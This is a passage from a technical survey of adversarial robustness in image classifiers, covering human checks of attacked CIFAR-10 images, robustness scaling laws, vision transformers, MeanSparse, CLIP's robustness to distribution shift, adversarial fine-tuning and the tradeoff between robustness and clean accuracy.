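A ceiling below 100% could be a flaw in the formula or could mean that some attacked images have no correct answer. The budget of 8/255 is supposed to be too small to change what an image shows, but this may not hold for images of only 32 by 32 pixels. Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images on which their record network failed under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, labelled each attacked image and rated their confidence as low or high. The people also labelled the original images.

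On average, the human raters correctly labelled about 64% of the attacked images, 25 percentage points less than for the originals. Every rater's accuracy fell by at least 21 points, so the attacks had made the images harder for people too. GPT-4 correctly labelled 44% of the attacked images.

The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the correct label, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. For 39% of these, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. One image of a horse, for instance, looked like a different animal after the attack. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

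The table gives the network's accuracy on the whole test set and with the invalid images removed. The human figures assume that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right under attack.

| | All 10,000 images | 9,273 valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Record network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People, estimated average | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The human average of 90.46% is close to the formula's ceiling of about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues took this as support for both figures, but the match may be partly a coincidence, because the ceiling depends on the form of the equation. The 727 invalid images are also only 7.3% of the test set, so they alone would put the ceiling at about 93%.

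The human study had only three participants, all members of the research team, who received little training for the task. Other raters or a different rule for validity could change the count. The attacks were designed to fool the network rather than the people, so the study does not show how well people would do against attacks aimed at them.

Removing the invalid images necessarily raises the network's score, because the raters examined only images that the network had got wrong. The gap to human accuracy is about 17 points with or without the invalid images, so they do not explain why the best network is so far behind people, though they may explain why perfect accuracy is impossible.

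Invalid images may also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the ten-step PGD attack used in training could turn an image of a horse into something between a horse and a dog, which adversarial training would still label "horse". They suggested removing invalid images from training as well as from tests, but did not measure whether this would help.

The problem may become more common as networks become more robust. Gaziv and colleagues had already found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. A robust network relies less on non-robust features, so an attacker has to change features that people also use.

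### Why another study found smaller returns

Debenedetti and colleagues had reached a more pessimistic conclusion a few months earlier. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 and varied the network size, loss function, activation function, number of attack steps, length of training and use of synthetic data. They divided the range of compute into 19 intervals, took the most robust network in each and fitted a power law:

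accuracy = 50.86 · FLOPs^0.01

Under this law, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01 ≈ 1.023, which would raise 60% accuracy to only 61.4%. The exponent is rounded to two decimal places, so the true gain could be anywhere from about half to one and a half times as large. Compute explained 76% of the variation in the fitted results. Electricity use rose almost in proportion to compute, with an exponent of 0.95, so ten times the compute would use about nine times the electricity.

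Debenedetti and colleagues used at most one million synthetic images, so extra compute mostly went into larger networks, more attack steps or repeated training on the same images, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues increased the number of new images along with the size of the network. According to their formula, increasing compute from 10²¹ to 10²² FLOPs with images of FID 1.65 adds 2.4 points. This is more than the 1.4 points above, but still a small gain for ten times the compute.

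Debenedetti and colleagues' results also suggested that data was the bottleneck. Robustness improved faster with compute when they added synthetic images. The results depended heavily on the loss function and weight averaging without these images, but adding them made those choices matter less and network size matter more.

The study probably underestimated what the best methods could achieve. The most robust of the 320 networks reached 60.14%. One run used a recipe for which Gowal and colleagues had reported 63.58%, but it reached only 59.92%. Debenedetti and colleagues checked their code and settings but did not find the reason, and suggested that such recipes might be sensitive to small details. They also ran each setting only once, because a single WideResNet-70-16 run took more than 16 days on four graphics cards.

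For language models, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the compute needed to bring a text attack's success rate against a spam classifier below 10% grew more slowly than the compute used for pretraining.

### Replacing the WideResNet

A better network design can improve robustness at the same scale. A vision transformer (ViT) divides an image into small patches and uses attention to let information from any patch influence any other. Transformers led the RobustBench ranking for ImageNet, but WideResNets led on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues suspected that transformers trailed on CIFAR because they needed more images than those small datasets contained.

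They trained transformers of two sizes on CIFAR-10 with the TRADES loss and the 50 million synthetic images that Wang and colleagues released. The training times in the table are calculated from the reported speeds on one cluster of Google TPUs.

| Network | Weights | Epochs | Approximate training time | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 2.6 hours | 94.35% | 71.31% |
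| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 8.5 hours | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 7.9 hours | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 43 hours | 95.76% | 74.97% |

After the same number of epochs, the smaller transformer was 0.6 points more robust than Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16, with a third as many weights and just over half the compute per forward pass. Training it three times as long helped slightly more than switching to the larger transformer, and took about the same time. This agrees with Bartoldson and colleagues' finding that earlier networks were trained too briefly for their size.

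The best transformer was 1.26 points ahead of Bartoldson and colleagues' record network. Both trained on about 500 million images, counting repeats, but the transformer had fewer weights. It also used 50 million different synthetic images, compared with the record network's 300 million, and its images were of lower quality. The result suggests that the constants in the scaling law depend on the network design. It does not show how much the limit would rise, because Wu, Song and colleagues did not fit a scaling law for transformers.

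They checked whether a different optimiser could explain the advantage. Switching a WideResNet-28-10 from its usual optimiser to Lion, which they used for the transformers, changed its robust accuracy only from 67.31% to 67.42%. The transformer, however, needed Lion, and reached only 75.06% clean accuracy with the WideResNet's usual optimiser.

Synthetic images were also essential. In a shorter set of runs, ViT-B/2 reached 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack when trained only on real images and 73.8% when 90% of its training images were synthetic. Wu, Song and colleagues found that 90% worked better for transformers than the 80% usual for WideResNets.

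### Adversarial training on ImageNet

Training on ImageNet takes more compute than training on CIFAR-10 because the images are much larger, so early results were modest. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reported a record accuracy of 38.61% under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255. The network, a Swin-B transformer that mostly compares patches within small regions of the image, was adversarially trained for only ten epochs with a five-step attack.

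Network design affected these results too. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* found that, of two kinds of transformer trained with the same basic method, Swin-B was 9.1 points more robust than ViT-B. Changes to the training method added 5.8 points for ViT-B but only 0.7 for Swin-B. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) replaced the layer that cuts the image into patches with a short series of convolutions. This small change at the start of the network improved robustness to the attack used in training, and even more to attacks under other norms.

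Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, then increased the network size and the amount of data together. They trained very large transformers on DataComp-1B, a collection of about a billion images from the web, as well as on ImageNet. Their method, AdvXL, reduced the cost in two ways:

- Most of the training used small images. The networks trained on 5.12 billion images, counting repeats, at 84 by 84 pixels, then on 38.4 million at 224 by 224 and 6.4 million at 336 by 336.
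- Each attack took only two or three steps.

These networks divide an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so the small images have 36 patches and the 224 by 224 images have 256. Processing a small image therefore takes about a seventh of the compute or less. By the earlier count of forward passes, a two-step attack and a weight update take seven units, compared with 23 for a ten-step attack and an update. Together, the smaller images and shorter attack reduce the training compute per image by a factor of about 23. Even so, the low-resolution stage would take as much compute as ten-step training on more than 200 million images at 224 by 224 pixels, or about 170 passes through ImageNet.

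The larger network, ViT-g/14, reached 71.0% robust accuracy and 83.9% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 11.4 points above the previous record, and it also set records under the ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms. The slightly smaller ViT-H/14 reached 69.8% with the same data, so most of the gain did not depend on the largest network. But the two results do not separate the effect of the web images from the effects of network design and longer training.

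This gain is much larger than the one Gowal and colleagues got from adding synthetic images to ImageNet, which was at most 0.9 points. Their generator was trained only on ImageNet, while DataComp-1B added real images from outside it. The networks also differed greatly in size, so we cannot tell how much of the difference came from the data.

### The current leaders

In July 2026, *VanillaBench* listed the top network on each of four RobustBench rankings. All four used MeanSparse, a change made to robust networks after training (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). The table shows their accuracy under AutoAttack before and after this change.

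| Dataset and budget | Original network | With MeanSparse | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 1.57 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 2.31 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 2.11 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 59.56% | 62.12% | 2.56 points |

The original CIFAR-10 network in the first row is the record network of Bartoldson and colleagues. The leader's score is 4.59 points higher than the 70.69% of Wang and colleagues. Larger-scale training and better data account for 3.02 of these points, and MeanSparse accounts for the other 1.57, about a third.

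These rankings omit some strong results. *VanillaBench* found no RobustBench model newer than 2024, and its top ImageNet score is almost nine points below what Wang, Li and colleagues reported. The CIFAR-10 transformer of Wu, Song and colleagues scored 74.97%, which would put it just behind the leader under AutoAttack.

MeanSparse changes how signals pass through a network without changing its weights. Each channel in the network is a set of internal values that respond to one kind of pattern. One pass through the training images gives the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel. An extra operation before each activation function then replaces every value within ασ of μ with μ and leaves other values unchanged. Amini and colleagues tested a range of values for α and chose one that improved robustness without losing much clean accuracy.

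Suppose a channel has a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.40, and α is 0.25. The operation then replaces all values between 0.10 and 0.30 with 0.20. If an attack moves a value from 0.25 to 0.29, the next layer still receives 0.20. Amini and colleagues argued that such small variations carry little useful information but give an attacker many opportunities.

The extra computation is small. Calculating the means and standard deviations took less than two minutes for two large CIFAR-10 networks and about an hour and a half for each of two ImageNet networks. But the method works only on a network that is already robust, so it does not remove the need for adversarial training, which takes much more computation.

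The gain may also be smaller than the one measured with AutoAttack. The operation has zero gradient near the mean, so it can mask gradients, as rounding an image does. It can also enlarge a change at the edge of the range. In the example, an attack that raises a value from 0.29 to 0.31 raises the next layer's input from 0.20 to 0.31, a change more than five times as large.

Amini and colleagues acknowledged the gradient masking and tested gradient-free attacks and an adaptive attack designed for MeanSparse. They reported that the adaptive attack lowered robust accuracy slightly but left it well above that of the original network. But the best attack recorded on RobustBench reduces the CIFAR-10 leader's robust accuracy to 73.10%, below that of the original network. By that measure, MeanSparse contributed none of the progress beyond Bartoldson and colleagues' record.

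## Large pretraining sets without adversarial training

The strongest ImageNet result in the previous section combined about a billion web images with adversarial training. Many widely used vision models learn from web collections of that size without training on adversarial examples. They classify sketches, paintings and photos from unusual camera angles much more accurately than earlier classifiers did, but they still fail under tiny worst-case perturbations.

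### Effective robustness

Accuracy on a new kind of image is a poor measure of robustness by itself, because models that do better on ordinary images usually do better on unusual ones too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated the two effects using 204 ImageNet models. For 78 models with no special robustness training, accuracy on the ImageNet test set almost perfectly predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2, a new test set whose creators closely followed the original procedure. The researchers defined a model's effective robustness as

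acc_new − β(acc_old)

Here acc_old is accuracy on the standard test set, acc_new is accuracy on the new one, and β predicts the acc_new of an ordinary model with the same acc_old. To find β, they fitted a straight line to the ordinary models after replacing each accuracy a with log(a/(1 − a)).

Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on the new test set, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. If the line predicts 68% and 81% respectively, the first model has an effective robustness of 7 points and the second has −5, although the second is more accurate on both test sets.

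A method can also raise effective robustness while making a model less accurate. Adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on a test that used the hardest of several nearly identical video frames. But among the ResNet-50s, adversarial training lowered accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points. Taori and colleagues therefore recommended also checking that a method raises accuracy on the new test set.

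They found that robustness to artificial changes, such as noise or adversarial perturbations, often did not carry over to natural changes in the source of the images. Only training on larger and more varied datasets helped with several natural shifts, but the gains were small and inconsistent. Models trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points, while two models trained on the same 300 million images from Google had 1.1 and −0.23 points.

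### What made CLIP robust

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, brought much larger gains. It was trained on 400 million web images and their captions. Its image encoder and text encoder produce similar lists of numbers, or embeddings, for an image and its caption. To classify a picture, CLIP compares the picture's embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled training images for the task. CLIP loses about six points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, compared with about 12 for most ImageNet models.

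*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their source, the captions used in training, the captions used for classification, and the contrastive loss that matches images with captions. Earlier work had largely ruled out the number of images. Training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy on both test sets, but the model stays on the same line, so its effective robustness does not change.

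To test how training on captions affects robustness, the researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one ResNet-50 on these images with their captions, as in CLIP, and another on the same images with class labels. The two models had about the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

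A second experiment used YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP does gain effective robustness. Fang and colleagues took a network trained on the images alone and fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. The network reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP. Even without a language model, it had almost the same effective robustness as CLIP.

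The wording of the classification captions did not explain CLIP's robustness either. In over a hundred trials, some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by as much as mixing in random guesses would. Random guesses are as accurate on new images as on old ones, so mixing them in reduces the drop in accuracy by making the model less accurate overall. Networks trained on ImageNet with contrastive losses had little or no effective robustness.

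This left the source of the images as the main cause. Captions help indirectly, because they let researchers collect varied images from the web without assigning each one a class. The best ImageNet model trained from scratch on the Flickr text alone had only 31.5% accuracy, so the comparison with CLIP assumes that the same trend continues at higher accuracies.

### Mixing data sources

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six sources, with 5 to 15 million image-text pairs from each, and found that none was best overall. Images from Shutterstock, a stock photo agency, gave the best results on sketches. Images from selected Reddit forums gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. Carefully curated sources such as Wikipedia did not consistently outperform lightly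 filtered web data.

Models trained on a mix of sources were less robust than models trained on the best source alone. Researchers replaced half of a 15-million-pair training set from LAION, which was collected from web pages, with pairs from YFCC. The resulting models fell on a line between the lines for models trained on each source separately. Training on all 30 million pairs gave nearly the same line. Averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on one source, also gave that line, so researchers can predict the effect of a mixture without training on it.

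Nguyen and colleagues explained the pattern with a linear classifier for two classes. Each dataset has a direction θ along which the classes differ and a signal-to-noise ratio s. For a classifier trained on data with direction θ, the accuracies on two test sets satisfy approximately

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = [s₂ cos(θ₂, θ) / (s₁ cos(θ₁, θ))] · Φ⁻¹(acc₁)

where Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The number of training examples cancels out. More data moves the classifier along its line, but only a change in θ changes the slope.

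For example, suppose the two test sets have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and equal signal-to-noise ratios. Training data with direction (1, 0) gives a slope of 0.60, and data with direction (0.96, 0.28) gives 0.83. An equal mixture has the average direction, (0.98, 0.14), and gives a slope of 0.71. If all three classifiers have 84% accuracy on the first test set, they would score about 73% (first source), 80% (second source) and 76% (mixture) on the second test set. Training on the mixture gives a less robust classifier than training on the better source alone, though a larger mixture could give higher accuracy on both test sets.

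In the same simplified setting, filtering data with an existing robust model also makes the new model more robust. LAION's creators used such a filter, discarding pairs whose image and caption CLIP rated too dissimilar. The theorem applies to LAION only if CLIP is more robust than a model trained on the unfiltered web data, which Nguyen and colleagues did not test.

*A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* reached a similar conclusion about sources in 2024, finding that neither LAION nor OpenAI's own dataset was the better training source for all ten visual factors. CLIP models were generally more robust than other ImageNet models to six of the ten.

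### Images that resemble the test sets

A large web collection may contain images much like those in the tests. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) reports that a LAION collection of about 400 million images contained near copies of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, while the ImageNet training set contained near copies of only 0.04%. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the drawings with no close match in LAION and up to 69% of those with a near copy.

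This does not prove that the matches caused the higher accuracy, because common objects in familiar styles may be easier to classify and also have more matches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed the matches and retrained CLIP:

1. For each test image, measure its similarity to the closest image in the ImageNet training set, using the embeddings of a separate CLIP model.
2. Remove every LAION image that is more similar to the test image than that.
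3. Train a new CLIP model on the remaining images.

They started with 200 million deduplicated LAION images and added the ImageNet training set. ImageNet-R, the other test set in the table, contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

| Images removed from the training set | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
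| Close matches to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Close matches to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Close matches to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Removing the close matches from CLIP's training data lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by only 5.4 points. CLIP still scored about 30 points higher than an ordinary ImageNet model with 68.3% accuracy, which would score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch.

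The pruned set still contained drawings. If a test image was a drawing of a dog, the method removed very similar drawings but kept drawings of cats and less similar ones of dogs. CLIP may therefore combine what it learns from photographs of dogs with what it learns from drawings of other things. The experiment rules out close matches as the main explanation, but it does not test how CLIP would perform on a style absent from its training data.

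The researchers also pruned in the opposite direction, removing the images least similar to the six test sets. A model trained on the remaining 100 million images performed about as well as one trained on 200 million. Because the researchers selected images by their similarity to the test sets, the smaller set might not work as well on other tests.

### How robustness varies with data and model size

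Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 public vision models with 20 million to 2.9 billion weights, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Some learned from class labels, some from captions and some from images alone. The tests covered six categories of altered images:

- random changes to hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- semi-transparent circles laid over the image
- semi-transparent patterns of polygons
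- objects cut out of their photographs and placed on artificial backgrounds
- 19 common corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity
- the paintings and other renditions in ImageNet-R

The researchers called these alterations attacks, but none was computed from a model's gradients, so they are closer to corruptions and distribution shifts than to worst-case perturbations. The team calculated the attack success rate for each of the six categories, then averaged the rates. ImageNet-R has no unaltered originals, so the team estimated its rate from accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes.

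Separate fits to the number of training images D and the number of weights N gave

attack success = 55.5 − 3.16 · log₁₀ D

attack success = 141.2 − 13.39 · log₁₀ N

in percent. Ten times as many images went with a success rate about 3.2 points lower, and ten times as many weights with one 13.4 points lower.

These are associations between existing models, and the larger models had usually trained on more images. The correlation between dataset and model size was 0.59, so a fit to dataset size alone credits the data with part of the benefit of larger models. Fitting both together gave

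attack success = 137.7 − 0.46 · log₁₀ D − 12.53 · log₁₀ N

With model size held fixed, ten times the data lowers the success rate by only about half a point, compared with 3.2 points when size is allowed to vary. The two estimates agree if models trained on ten times as many images had about 1.6 times as many weights on average. By the joint formula, that difference in size would account for most of the 3.2 points.

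The joint fit may underestimate the effect of data, though, because it does not control for architecture or training method. Most of the models with the largest datasets were trained on captions, without ImageNet labels, which could hide some of the benefit of their data.

Comparisons within one architecture suggest a larger effect. For a CLIP model with 428 million weights, increasing the training set from 400 million to 2.5 billion images from one source, MetaCLIP, lowered average attack success from 27.1% to 24.3%, or 3.5 points per tenfold increase. For the image model BEiTv2, average attack success fell from 25.4% to 20.1% when training included ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet that increased the number of images about 12 times. Two comparisons cannot establish a general rate, but both improvements are much larger than the joint formula predicts.

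### Curated and uncurated images

The most robust models in the comparison were not trained on the most data. DINOv2, a family of models that learn from images without labels or captions, was trained on a curated set of 142 million images. The averages in the table are calculated from the results for the six categories.

| Model | Weights | Training images | Circles | Common corruptions | ImageNet-R | Average of all six |
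|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 1.2 million | 80.4% | 39.3% | 56.5% | 47.5% |
| SwinV2-L | 198 million | 14 million | 9.5% | 16.4% | 29.7% | 16.8% |
| DINOv2-S | 23 million | 142 million | 60.2% | 28.3% | 40.7% | 32.6% |
| DINOv2-G | 1.1 billion | 142 million | 13.4% | 9.6% | 17.9% | 10.3% |
| SigLIP 2 SO400 | 1.1 billion | 22 billion | 35.9% | 16.7% | 4.0% | 15.6% |
| PaliGemma | 2.9 billion | 22 billion | 66.7% | 32.2% | 15.1% | 32.0% |

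DINOv2-G and SigLIP 2 SO400 are almost the same size, but SigLIP 2, an image-and-text model, was trained on 155 times as many images. Attacks succeeded less often on average against DINOv2-G, while SigLIP 2 did much better on paintings and other renditions. SigLIP 2's web training images probably included many such pictures. PaliGemma, the largest model, was only slightly more robust on average than DINOv2-S, which had less than a hundredth as many weights.

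Zimmerli and colleagues concluded that careful curation can matter more than volume. The comparison with SigLIP 2 cannot prove this, because the training methods also differed. When the researchers fitted web-crawled and other datasets separately, the slopes were almost the same, at about 4.4 points per tenfold increase in data. But models trained on web-crawled images needed about 30 times as many images to reach the same average success rate.

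Curation can also create weaknesses. A CLIP model trained on DFN-2B, a heavily filtered set of two billion images, was more robust to colour changes and light corruptions than the MetaCLIP models of the same size. But with the most opaque circles, it misclassified 87.7% of the images it had initially classified correctly, compared with 77.3% for the MetaCLIP model trained on 2.5 billion images. Zimmerli and colleagues suggested that the filter may have removed pictures of partly hidden objects.

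A small amount of targeted training can match broad pretraining on one kind of change. In the ten-class test described earlier, the ResNet-50 fine-tuned on a single polygon pattern reached 87.2% accuracy on a different, more opaque pattern, compared with 86.5% for DINOv2-B and 26.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. But that pattern had familiar colours, and the protection did not carry over to new colours. Training on random patterns in two colour schemes worked best on new combinations of shape and colour.

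### Why white-box attacks still succeed

Pretraining on varied images does not protect a model from perturbations computed against it. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) tested CLIP with AutoAttack at a perturbation limit of 1/255, a quarter of the usual limit for ImageNet. CLIP's average accuracy over 14 datasets fell from 62.03% to 0.05%.

Ordinary pretraining rewards a model for using any pattern that helps it classify unmodified images, including the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described. More images of the same kind let the model estimate these patterns more precisely but do not make them less useful. In the earlier example with one robust and one non-robust feature, ordinary training used the true means and variances, as a learner with unlimited data would, and accuracy under attack was still 9%.

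More data brought robustness in the Gaussian example of Schmidt and colleagues because every feature was robust. On CIFAR-10, the 500,000 extra images that Carmon and colleagues used gave no robustness without adversarial training, which fits the less favourable case where some features are not robust.

Zimmerli and colleagues did not test gradient-based attacks, so their formulas do not predict robustness to them. The scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues predicts this robustness, but it applies to networks trained on attacked images.

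### Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP

Adversarial fine-tuning adds this missing protection to a model that has already learned from a large dataset. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes two common approaches for CLIP. The first, TeCoA, uses labelled images, usually from ImageNet:

1. Compute a text embedding for each class from a caption such as "a photo of a dog".
2. Use PGD to find a perturbation that makes the image match the wrong caption.
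3. Update the image encoder so that the perturbed image matches the correct one.

Researchers then test the model on other datasets without training on them. TeCoA tends to overfit to the dataset used for fine-tuning. The second approach, FARE, tries to avoid this by using neither labels nor the text encoder. It minimises the average over the images of

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f_θ(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖²

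where f₀ is the original image encoder and f_θ the one in training. The attack moves an image's embedding as far as it can from the original, and training pulls it back. If the embedding barely moves, the image will usually still match the same caption.

Adversarial fine-tuning takes little compute compared with pretraining. By the earlier count, two epochs on ImageNet with a ten-step attack take as much compute as about 60 million forward passes on single images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP on 200 million images for 32 epochs, which takes about 19 billion for the image encoder alone. Adversarial fine-tuning would add about 0.3% to that, though it would take nearly eight times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning on the same images.

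The main drawback of adversarial fine-tuning is lower accuracy on clean (unmodified) images. In *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), adversarially fine-tuned CLIP models did much better than the original under attack on 13 image datasets, but lost some clean accuracy. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* tries to reduce this drop by fine-tuning on web images and captions with the same kind of loss function as in pretraining. The attacks can distort the embeddings so much that training on the attacked examples damages the encoder. Adding a penalty on large embedding shifts markedly improved clean accuracy, and the final method also limits changes in the model's scores for each caption.

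*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) found that larger image encoders improve accuracy on both clean and adversarial images, using ImageNet and 14 other datasets and a 20-step PGD attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack. It also tested visual prompt tuning, which trains a few extra inputs to the encoder instead of all its weights, but the attack still has to compute gradients through the whole encoder.

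Protecting only the image encoder can leave a model vulnerable to attackers who edit the text. *Robustness in Both Domains* therefore also fine-tuned the text encoder adversarially, with a method called LEAF. The resulting model was the most accurate of those compared on a news classification task at all five attack strengths.

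## What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Adversarially fine-tuned CLIP models lose some accuracy on unmodified images, and so do most networks trained on adversarial examples from the start. The loss matters because deployed systems receive nearly all unmodified inputs. Researchers disagree about whether better data or better training could prevent this.

### Accurate features that an attacker can reverse

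In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued that robustness unavoidably lowers clean accuracy on some tasks. They proved this for a simple task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weaker features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.04. The first feature identifies the class 95% of the time, and a single weak feature only 52% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has a mean of 0.04y and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is almost always right. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.08 moves that average from 0.04 to −0.04 on positive examples, which makes its sign almost always wrong. The attack is far too small to reverse the first feature, so a classifier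 that uses only that feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

No classifier can combine the two advantages. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy against a budget of 2η or more is at most

p/(1 − p) · δ

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

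The limit arises because attacked examples of one class look the same as some ordinary examples of the other. After the attack, 95% of positive examples have a positive first feature and weak features typical of the negative class. The 5% of unmodified negative examples whose first feature is wrong have the same combination. A classifier that labels the attacked positives correctly must mislabel these negatives, so its robust accuracy can be at most 19 times its clean error.

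The limit applies even to a classifier that knows the exact distribution, so more data would not help. In this example, a standard linear classifier trained on unlimited clean data has over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. An adversarially trained linear classifier has 95% on both.

Tsipras and colleagues saw similar behaviour in linear classifiers trained to distinguish fives from sevens in MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while adversarial training did not. Ordinary training on the strongly related pixels alone also produced a robust classifier, and adding more pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

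### How far apart the classes are

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied that real image classes do not overlap in this way. For every image in four datasets, they found the closest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest of these ℓ∞ distances, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and a few duplicate or very noisy images excluded.

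| Dataset | Between test and training images | Between training images | Attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

Even if an attacker moved two CIFAR-10 images of different classes towards each other, the two perturbations together would cover only 0.062 of the 0.212 distance between them.

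Yang and colleagues proved that a classifier can be perfectly accurate on both clean and perturbed images if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose any two possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier gives each input the class of the nearest possible image. An unmodified image is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from every other. After a perturbation smaller than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

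The theorem covers all possible images, but the measurements cover only those in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledged this difference but argued that close pairs must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets.

Large distances between sampled images do not rule out a conflict between accuracy and robustness, because samples from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues are also far apart. Two examples with 10,000 noisy features almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, which is 50 times the attacker's budget of 0.08. Yet the two classes overlap, and no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on this distribution.

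Human vision is better evidence that robustness and clean accuracy are compatible. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* points out that researchers choose perturbations too small for people to notice, so a person is already an accurate and robust classifier. This holds for most CIFAR-10 images at the usual budget of 8/255, but in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, about 7% of the test images no longer showed a recognisable object of the right class after an attack.

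### How limited data creates a cost

Adversarial training can raise clean error even when a perfect robust solution exists and every perturbed example is labeled correctly. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* shows how this happens in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features.

Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with a target of 1. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the learner picks the smallest, (0, 0, 1). A perturbed copy of the example, (1, 1, 0), also has a target of 1. The smallest weights that fit both are (0.5, 0.5, 1).

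Suppose the features of new inputs are independent with mean zero, and that the first has variance 1 and the second has variance 10. An error in the second weight then does ten times as much damage as an equal error in the first.

| Training method | Weights | Mean squared error on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Original example only | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 |
| Original and perturbed examples | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 2.75 |
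| Robust self-training | (0.91, 0.09, 1) | 0.09 |

The perturbed example moves the first weight closer to its true value but the second further from it, and the second weight affects predictions more because its feature varies more. This variation can be estimated from unlabelled inputs, but not from the two training examples alone. Robust self-training fits both examples and, among the weights that do so, chooses those whose predictions on unlabelled inputs differ least from the ordinary model's.

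The paper proves that, for linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training never has higher clean error than the ordinary model. Its robust error is equally low. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) had already found a similar pattern in a simple curve-fitting problem, where more training examples narrowed the gap in clean error and self-training removed most of it.

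On CIFAR-10, self-training reduced but did not eliminate the loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness. The table shows the effect of 500,000 unlabelled images on a WideResNet-28-10, tested with a 20-step attack at 8/255.

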